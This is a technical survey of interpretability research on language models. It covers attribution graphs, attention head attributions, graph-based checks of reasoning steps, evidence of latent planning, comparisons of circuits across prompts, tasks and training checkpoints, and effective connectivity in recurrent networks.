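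Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. They attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature on the query side interacted with a "title before a name" feature on the key side. If the text contained several aunts, the name would have to attend to the nearest title, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how the model would use position to do that.

One edge can also have several independent causes. If the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" partly because "Mary" features match "token after Mary" features, and partly because both tokens have "name of an aunt or uncle" features. The two matches are largely independent because the cross terms between them are weak, but a single arrow from "Sue" to the answer would combine both causes.

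For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported the earlier guess. The relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when it calls for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C. But they couldn't fully explain how the model computes these features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

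In one example, Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of that. In both cases, the features leading to the answer received input from "banana" features and generic noun features, and the small differences in those inputs between the two prompts didn't explain why the answers differed.

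The main difference was in the attention heads. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the signal for yellow, and another, discordance heads, carried it for red. Banana and yellow features together raised the attention score of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads, while banana and red did the opposite. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph without head loadings would show similar inputs leading to opposite answers, but not why.

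The same heads seem to check other statements. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers that differ by five interact with features for "5", and the concordance heads attend to the "5". Again, there is no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

These are case studies on one model, and Kamath and colleagues often had to intervene on many heads to change an answer. When one head stopped attending, later heads seemed to compensate. When they froze attention in the other heads, they could produce the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. The heads' names also describe only their roles on these prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying heads, modelled on displays that show how a feature behaves across a wide range of text.

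### Making attention easier to explain

Much of the later research tries to describe attention more briefly than by listing all feature pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens. Reaching 90% of the total attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Positions with zero attention have exactly zero attribution, so researchers can skip them. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

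*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into rules of the form "when one feature occurs somewhere before another, a particular output feature becomes more or less likely." *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead looks for low-dimensional signals that components write to a token and that heads later read when they attend to it.

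Ameisen and colleagues suspect that several attention heads can share one attention pattern, much as several neurons can share one feature. If so, explaining each head separately could mislead. Multitoken transcoders, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, allow for this by giving every feature its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried these and other alternatives but set them aside because errors accumulated.

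Widely available software still lacks attention attribution. In 2026, Draye and colleagues froze attention in the graphs from their open-source library and listed attributing it as an important next step.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

A graph includes only active features, which keeps it small but leaves out any inactive features that matter to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in how Haiku handles questions about people. Some features make the model more likely to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress those features. When Haiku invents facts about someone, it may be because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features.

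Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the question and −4 from a feature for a famous name. Its total input is −1, which is below its threshold, so its activation is 0. The graph omits both the feature and the −4 edge that kept it inactive, even though the model might have declined to answer if that edge had been absent.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features that were active in at least one of each pair. This works when a researcher can think of a suitable contrast. A more automatic option would be to ablate active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on, but they only suggest it.

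### Error nodes as missing causes

The graph also doesn't show what produces the transcoder's errors. Error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to predict, have outgoing edges because the unpredicted part affects later features, but they have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

The missing part can be substantial. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for their 18-layer research model. One cause is that no transcoder has a feature for every concept a large model may represent.

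Errors are probably worst on unusual text. In one example, the prompt is a request for an office macro that steals passwords, with scrambled spelling and capitalization to hide the request. Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph shows the features behind the refusal but can't connect them to anything in the request. Safety researchers would want to understand prompts like this one, but the transcoder's training data included little similar text.

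### From one prediction to a whole text

Even a complete attribution graph would explain only the prediction at one position. A language model generates a sentence by choosing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Explaining a twenty-token sentence would require twenty graphs, with each chosen token becoming an input node in all the later ones.

A graph also leaves out the sampling of each token. If the model gives "an" a probability of 60% and "a" 40%, a graph can explain those probabilities, but not why the random draw produced "an". The next graph then takes "an" as given. It still includes features from earlier positions as nodes, since later positions can attend to them, so information can reach a later prediction both through the chosen tokens and directly from those features. *DifFRACT* has a similar limit in image generation, because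 its graph takes the noisy image entering the current step as an input and doesn't trace how earlier steps produced it.

### A graph for each reasoning step

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each step to test whether the graphs of wrong steps differ from those of correct ones.

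They replaced every MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a per-layer transcoder that has about 131,000 features, of which 128 are active at a time. For each step, they traced the prediction at the step's last token, pruned the graph, and summarised it in a fixed list of numbers:

- general measures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- the strength and influence of the active features, and how they are distributed over the layers
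- the shape of the graph, such as its density and the length of its paths

They then trained a standard classifier, based on decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The steps came from logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept only steps on which a program and a larger language model agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a valid calculation from a wrong number.

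The table compares the graph method with the best, on each measure, of ten other methods that use either the model's output probabilities or its internal activations. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors.

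| Dataset | Wrong steps | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best other | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but not enough for a practical detector. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. Catching 114 of them would also mean flagging roughly 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use and present it as a scientific instrument.

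The connections in the graph contributed least to the arithmetic result. Removing the measures of graph shape lowered AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of feature strength and influence lowered it to 88.3. The classifier therefore seems to rely more on which features are active and how strongly than on how they connect, so its success is only weak evidence that the edges in the graph are correct.

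The token at which a graph is taken also limits what it can explain. At the last token of "7 * 14 = 98", the model has already written 98 and is predicting what comes next. The graph might therefore reflect how the model processes a mistake it has already written, rather than the computation that caused it. Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs from the last token before each step. AUROC for arithmetic fell to 86.0 but stayed well above the other methods, so some sign of the error exists before the model writes the step. For GSM8K, the position made almost no difference.

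Errors look different in different tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on logic, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three datasets scored 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K, close to the scores of classifiers trained on each alone.

Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct a mistake. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 to 14. The graph for this step contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers returned to the point before the error and set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions show that the features affected what the model wrote.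 But, as with the late-layer features in the MIT licence example, suppressing a last-layer feature doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early.

### Features for words still to come

Planning is harder to study with separate graphs, because it links an early prediction to a word the model writes later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

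The second condition rules out weaker evidence. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already have an active feature for "Austin", and removing that feature may stop the model from writing "Austin" after "is". But the model would write "is" anyway, so the feature doesn't shape the words in between. Reading a future word from a model's activations is even weaker evidence, since the model might not use that information.

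In the researchers' simplest test, the model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected word is "accountant", so the model should first write "an". A second test uses small subtraction problems about animals, where the model has to write "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using graphs with per-layer transcoders.

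| Parameters | Correct "an" | Correct "is" | Features for the planned word, when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never | Seldom active |
| 4 billion | Some of the time | Just below chance | Far fewer active when the model fails |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Always | Many active, even when the model fails |

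When small models failed, they got the arithmetic right but used the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

In the graph of the largest model, a feature for "accountant" activates features that promote "an". A single graph can show this because the feature for the later word is already active where the model predicts the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied the features by five on sentences the models had got wrong, the results improved a great deal. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is more common and which the models produce by default.

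The effect on "an" could have come directly from the "accountant" feature, without the intermediate step in the graph. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all other features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. This supports the path the graph shows, from "accountant" through the "an" features to the output.

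A Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", was less successful. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the few planning features had little effect.

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the last word of a line and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

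A graph for the final word showed features for the rhyme moving from the end of the first line to a point shortly before the end of the second. But that graph takes the rest of the second line as given, so it can't show whether the coming rhyme influenced those words. To find out, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line, added features for a different rhyme, and had the model write the whole second line again.

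The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They also changed some of the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often after both lines. The new wording didn't make the new rhyme more likely than the old wording did, so there was no strong sign of backward planning.

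The researchers did find some planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had an active feature for a specific word before they reached it, such as "night" before "in the night". Strengthening such features while the models continued children's stories often made them write the word, and sometimes a whole phrase leading up to it. The larger models adapted the phrase more often, but the result depended heavily on how much the researchers strengthened the feature.

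## Using one diagram for many prompts and training checkpoints

An attribution graph describes a single prediction, but researchers usually want to know how a model does a whole kind of task, such as adding numbers or copying names. They can make a diagram that applies to more than one prompt either by averaging each edge's measured effect over many prompts or by reading the connections from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

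Averaging over prompts works if the model handles them all in the same way. If it doesn't, the average mixes several mechanisms and can show paths that the model doesn't use on any single prompt. One way to check is to draw separate diagrams for different groups of prompts and compare them. But differences between the diagrams don't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ, because a search can return different diagrams for the same computation.

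### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this check with their copying task, in which only the words change. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and must then produce the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. A typical word occurs about 2.4 times per million training tokens in the rarest band and about 100 times in the most common. The researchers used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur.

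They ran ACDC on each of the five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with newly sampled words each time. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band, while the smallest solved only 30–67%. In the larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Deleting any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

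The table compares the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The "strict core" contains only edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions.

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of strict core, relative to full circuit | Transfer of band-specific edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
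| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Someone looking only at the edges could easily conclude that larger models develop separate machinery for rare words. Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. The circuits for rare words are also bigger in the four larger models. The share of a circuit's edges that appear in all five conditions falls from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest.

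The last column of the table contradicts that conclusion. The researchers took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band, added them to the strict core, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The edges that ACDC selects only for rare words therefore help almost as much with common words.

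The strict core loses so much accuracy because it leaves out edges that ACDC selected in most but not all conditions. Keeping every edge that appears in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

Repeated runs on the same band also gave quite different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit was about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on its own. This can happen when either of two edges can do the same job. ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, since that edge looks unnecessary, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences between prompts can decide which edge survives.

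Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients, a different search method, gave the same result. It selected largely different edges from ACDC, but its circuits were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on other bands.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final token with its value from a prompt in another band. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output then switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, where the stream may contain little more than the chosen answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but the model could still have reached it by different steps.

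Word frequency did have one effect, which the circuits don't show. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled later for rare words, at 78–90% of the network's depth compared with 61–72% for common ones. They couldn't explain the delay. A diagram with the same edges for both kinds of word would show the connections correctly but omit this difference in timing.

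### How small a difference the tests could detect

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two mechanisms, because failing to find specialised circuits is weak evidence against them if the tests couldn't have detected them. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and ablating the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

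The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect two separate mechanisms in a four-layer network, but they might miss a subtler mixture in a pretrained language model.

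The researchers estimate that the main transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find that band-specific edges helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped other bands. They attribute this to their ablation method, which replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, because the advantage almost disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

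That explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could hardly show up. Replacing activations with averages instead produced a larger difference in those models, 5 to 7 points, but it wasn't statistically significant. The models may still have a small amount of real specialisation.

The circuits also either kept or dropped each edge at all token positions together. If the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a transferred circuit would keep the edge at both, and the transfer would look better than it should. The researchers checked how attribution to the shared edges was distributed across the five positions where the clean and corrupted prompts differ. The distribution varied slightly more between bands than between runs on the same band. The gap in cosine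 similarity was only 0.002 to 0.006, but it was statistically reliable, so position-aware circuits might show differences that these circuits can't.

On a second task, subject–verb agreement, 94–99% of the benefit of band-specific edges transferred. Circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger here, so their larger size in the copying task is probably not a general effect of rarity.

### Keeping a node or keeping an edge

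Some tests of a circuit can hide whether its edges are right. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In a source-level test, if at least one of a node's outgoing edges is selected, all of them carry their normal values. If a search selects two of an attention head's forty outgoing edges, the source-level test also restores the other thirty-eight.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the strict core. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it was about 97% instead of about 12%. The gap is partly due to the strict core being incomplete, so it can't be used to estimate how much source-level tests exaggerate the accuracy of ordinary circuits. But it shows that a diagram can list the right nodes, omit most of the important connections between them, and still get a nearly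 perfect source-level score. Researchers who compare circuits for different groups of prompts at source level could also conclude that the circuits are equivalent when they match only because the test restored missing edges.

### When prompts use different signals

Changing the frequency of the words doesn't alter the method for solving the copying task, but changing their order might, because it can change which clues are available. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name-completion task. They used 15 wordings and put the correct name first in some prompts and second in others.

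Their method, ACC++, starts from a head's attention score and splits the matrix that combines its query and key weights into pairs of directions:

s = Σ_k (x_qᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_k′)

Here x_q and x_k′ are the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions, u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of directions, and σ_k is the pair's strength. Because x_q is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the method can compute how much each component contributes along each direction. It removes the most influential contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and the method then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced them.

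The researchers grouped the circuits by the signals they share. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, and the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups based on the wording. The right way to divide the prompts therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

In GPT-2 small, one of the name mover heads, head 9 in layer 9, plays the same role in both groups of prompts but receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to the marked name. When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A single diagram would show the same name mover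 for both groups and would probably list the earlier heads from both as its inputs, including some that play no part in a given prompt.

This finding has the weakness that the frequency study exposed. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues compared the circuits' structure without testing whether a circuit for one group also works for the other. Still, extraction noise is unlikely to sort the circuits so neatly by name order, and the signals into the name mover came from different heads and pointed in partly opposite directions. A stronger test would put the "second item" signal on the first name and check whether the name mover follows it.

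The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote them, and they passed a statistical test of whether they fit for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

They also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Components were largely the same across languages, so the languages differed mainly in the signals. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, as expected for closely related languages, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

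### Addition with longer and shorter numbers

Sun turned the variation between prompts into a measure of the model. Divide a task into subtasks, score every edge on each subtask, and rank the edges by score. Circuit stability is then

stability = min_S E[ρ(c_s, c_s′)]

where c_s and c_s′ are the edge scores for two subtasks drawn at random from a division S, ρ is the correlation between their rankings, and the minimum covers all the divisions under study. High stability means that the same edges matter most whichever subtask the model is working on.

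Sun got the five or so families of addition problems in Gemma-2-2B by linking any two kinds of problem with a correlation of at least 0.6. The number of families depends on that threshold. At 0.4, all 64 kinds belong to one family, so every kind shares some of its important edges with others. As the threshold rises towards 1, each kind ends up in its own family. The most robust split, which separates problems by which number is longer, appears at around 0.53.

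That split is odd, because addition gives the same result in either order, so a model could treat 12 + 3456 like 3456 + 12. Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 problems of each kind. The model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring kinds in different families, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

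The accuracy gap supports the circuits without depending on the edge scores. But it doesn't prove that the model uses separate methods, since one method could make more mistakes in one order than in the other. The ranking covers every edge in the model, most of which probably have little effect, and noise in their ranks can lower the correlation between two subtasks even when they share a mechanism. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, Sun didn't test whether the structural differences correspond to differences in function. Running the circuit for one family on problems from another would help settle this.

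### Circuits that serve every task

A diagram for a task should also describe something specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear for at least half of the prompts. They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and the specificity gap:

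gap(A) = Δ_AA − mean of Δ_AB over all other tasks B

Here Δ_AB is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. A gap near zero means ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy on A about as much as ablating A's own circuit.

They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as nodes and with whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) as nodes. They also used two scoring methods, attribution patching with averaged gradients and relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the nonlinear parts of the network.

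| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

A diagram of components is thus stable from prompt to prompt, but it is nearly the same for every task. A diagram of neurons is specific to its task, but it covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt. The exception is name completion, where ablating the neuron circuit made no difference to accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in Gemma-2-2B, the only model on which the researchers tried them.

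Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from the MLP layers, which are too coarse as single nodes to distinguish addition from a science question. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of its nodes has about 23. With averaged gradients, more than 93% of the nodes in the circuits of the two Gemma models were MLP layers. Any two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 MLP layers must share at least 18 of them, however different the tasks are. Ablating that many MLP layers would damage almost any ability.

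The problem extends beyond the shared layers. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing these components usually damaged other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from. Addition was the exception, because removing its components destroyed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Each circuit here is a set of nodes plus all the edges between them, so this study wouldn't detect two tasks using the same components through different connections. The scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that averaged gradients produced for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

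Li and Subramani suggest that many tasks could rely on the same general operations, such as retrieving an item from the text, and that reusing components in this way might help a model to generalise. Earlier studies of related tasks took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. If addition and science questions share nearly as many components as related tasks do, that inference needs a comparison with unrelated tasks.

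### Reading the diagram from the weights

The other way to get a general diagram avoids choosing a set of prompts. A transcoder feature has the same encoder and decoder vectors on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the decoder vectors of a source feature s by the encoder vector of a target feature t to get a virtual weight:

V_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ e_t

The symbols are the same as in the attribution graph, but there is no Jacobian. The virtual weight covers only the direct route along the residual stream at one token position, because routes through attention change with the prompt. For a given prompt, multiplying V by the activation of the source s gives its direct contribution to the target's input, apart from scaling by normalisation.

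Most of these weights are hard to interpret because of interference. A transcoder can have millions of features, but the residual stream has only thousands of dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.03, positive or negative. Among ten million random directions, some will have a cosine similarity above 0.15 with any given direction. Every feature therefore has nonzero weights to a huge number of others.

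If two features are never active on the same token, a large weight between them doesn't increase the loss, so training can leave it in place. A diagram of the weights shows it as a strong connection, but no signal ever passes along it.

Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Their expected residual attribution is

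ERA_{s→t} = E[1(a_t > 0) · a_s] · V_{s→t}

where E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, a_s and a_t are the activations, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. The target-weighted form counts tokens more if the target is strongly active on them:

TWERA_{s→t} = (E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t]) · V_{s→t}

Suppose a target feature for Danish money has a virtual weight of 0.5 from a "Copenhagen" feature and 2 from a feature for computer code. Going by the weights alone, the code feature is the stronger input. In a dataset of 1,000 tokens, the target is active on 20, and the code feature is inactive on all 20. On 10 of these tokens, the Copenhagen feature has an activation of 4 and the target has an activation of 3. On the other 10, the Copenhagen feature is inactive and the target has an activation of 1.

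The Copenhagen feature's average in the first formula is 10 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04, so its ERA is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. For the target-weighted form, E[a_t · a_s] is 10 × 3 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.12 and E[a_t] is (30 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.04. Their ratio is 3, so the TWERA is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The code feature scores 0 on both measures, so neither shows the false connection.

The ERA is small mainly because the target is rarely active. Dividing by E[a_t] removes that effect, so the TWERA can be read as the source's average contribution when the target is active, weighted by the target's activation. This makes it easier to compare the inputs of rare and common features.

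Both formulas remove interference by counting only tokens on which the target is active. This also makes them miss inhibition, because a feature that successfully inhibits the target makes it inactive. If the code feature had a weight of −2 and switched the money feature off whenever both would otherwise have been active, both scores would still be 0, as they are for unrelated features. If the inhibition were weaker and left the money feature slightly active, the scores would be negative.

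In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for famous people switch off the "can't answer" features through a connection of this kind. To find it, a researcher needs to know which tokens would have activated the target without the inhibitor, and activations from ordinary runs don't show that. The raw weight of −2 does show the inhibition, but it is mixed in with all the negative weights that are only interference.

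The correction also makes the diagram depend on prompts again, which reading the weights was meant to avoid. A different dataset would give different averages and therefore a different diagram. If an unusual prompt activates two features that never occur together in the dataset, the weight between them has a real effect, but the corrected diagram shows no connection.

### The same algorithm in different heads

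A model's weights change until training ends, and companies and researchers often train a model further after that. A diagram drawn from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at some point in training) may therefore not fit the next.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several simple tasks, including name completion, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A head that copied the name at one checkpoint could stop doing so later, while another took over. The size of the circuits also fluctuated. But the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes.

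A diagram that labels its boxes with specific heads can therefore become outdated even when the model's behaviour and method stay the same. Labelling the boxes by role, such as "find the repeated name", "reduce attention to it" and "copy the other name", can keep the diagram correct for longer.

The prompts within a task may also share fewer components as training goes on. Li and Subramani measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, and found it was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. They couldn't tell how much the shared components mattered at each stage, because the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of that time.

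Describing a circuit by the roles of its heads isn't enough to intervene on it. To ablate the name-copying heads at a new checkpoint, a researcher has to find them again.

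## Recurrent networks, where the same connections act differently over time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a vector of numbers called its state, and at each timestep it calculates a new state from the old one and the latest input. It uses the same weights every time, but a connection's effect depends on the state, which changes at every step. An arrow in a static diagram can therefore show a weight accurately but misrepresent what the network is doing at a given timestep.

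### Folded and unrolled graphs

A static diagram of an RNN is also called a folded graph, because it merges the unrolled graph's copies of each unit into one. Neuroscientists face the same choice between folded and unrolled graphs when they map how neurons influence each other. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, give an exact rule for folding. The folded graph has an arrow from neuron u to neuron v if u influences v at least once in the recording, either at the same time or within a set number of steps afterwards.

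Each unrolled graph folds into only one diagram, but many unrolled graphs can fold into the same diagram. For example, a folded graph might have arrows from A to B and from B to C, in a network that runs for two steps. Each connection could be in use at step 1, step 2 or both, so there are nine possible unrolled graphs. A signal can get from A to C only if the first connection is in use at step 1 and the second at step 2, which is true in only four of the nine.

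Loops in the folded graph are ambiguous for the same reason. The graph shows feedback between two neurons if each influences the other at some time, even if no signal ever travels from one to the other and back.

### The influence of one unit on another

A simple RNN updates its state by

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + b + u(t))

where h(t) is the state at time t, W is the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving unit, b is a constant and u(t) is the input. If a unit's total is above zero, a small change in what it receives changes its output by the same amount. If the total is below zero, the output stays at zero and the change has no effect. The Jacobian of one step is therefore W with the rows of all inactive units set to zero. This is the network's effective connectivity at that step, as opposed to its fixed weights.

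Suppose a network has three units, with a weight of 1 from A to B, a weight of 1 from B to C, and no other connections or constants. A and B start at 1 and C starts at 0. At step 1, A receives an input of 1, and all three units are at 1. At step 2, B is still active and C again receives 1 from it, but C also receives an external input of −3, so its total is −2 and it becomes inactive.

A signal from A needs two steps to reach C. Raising A from 1 to 1.1 at the start raises B to 1.1 after step 1, but C's total at step 2 is then −1.9, so C stays at 0 and the true effect is zero. The product of the two steps' Jacobians, J₂J₁, also gives zero for this effect, because C's row in J₂ is zero.

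Squaring the weight matrix gives an effect of 1 instead. Averaging the Jacobians first doesn't fix the problem. The average connection strength is 1 from A to B and 0.5 from B to C, so squaring the average Jacobian gives an effect of 0.5. Averaging also discards the order of events, as the table shows.

| Calculation of A's two-step effect on C | C inactive at step 2 | C inactive at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
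| Weight matrix squared | 1 | 1 |
| Average Jacobian squared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jacobians multiplied in order | 0 | 1 |

Even the correct product describes only the effects of small changes. If A started at 4 instead of 1, B would pass on 4, C's total would be 1, and C would become active.

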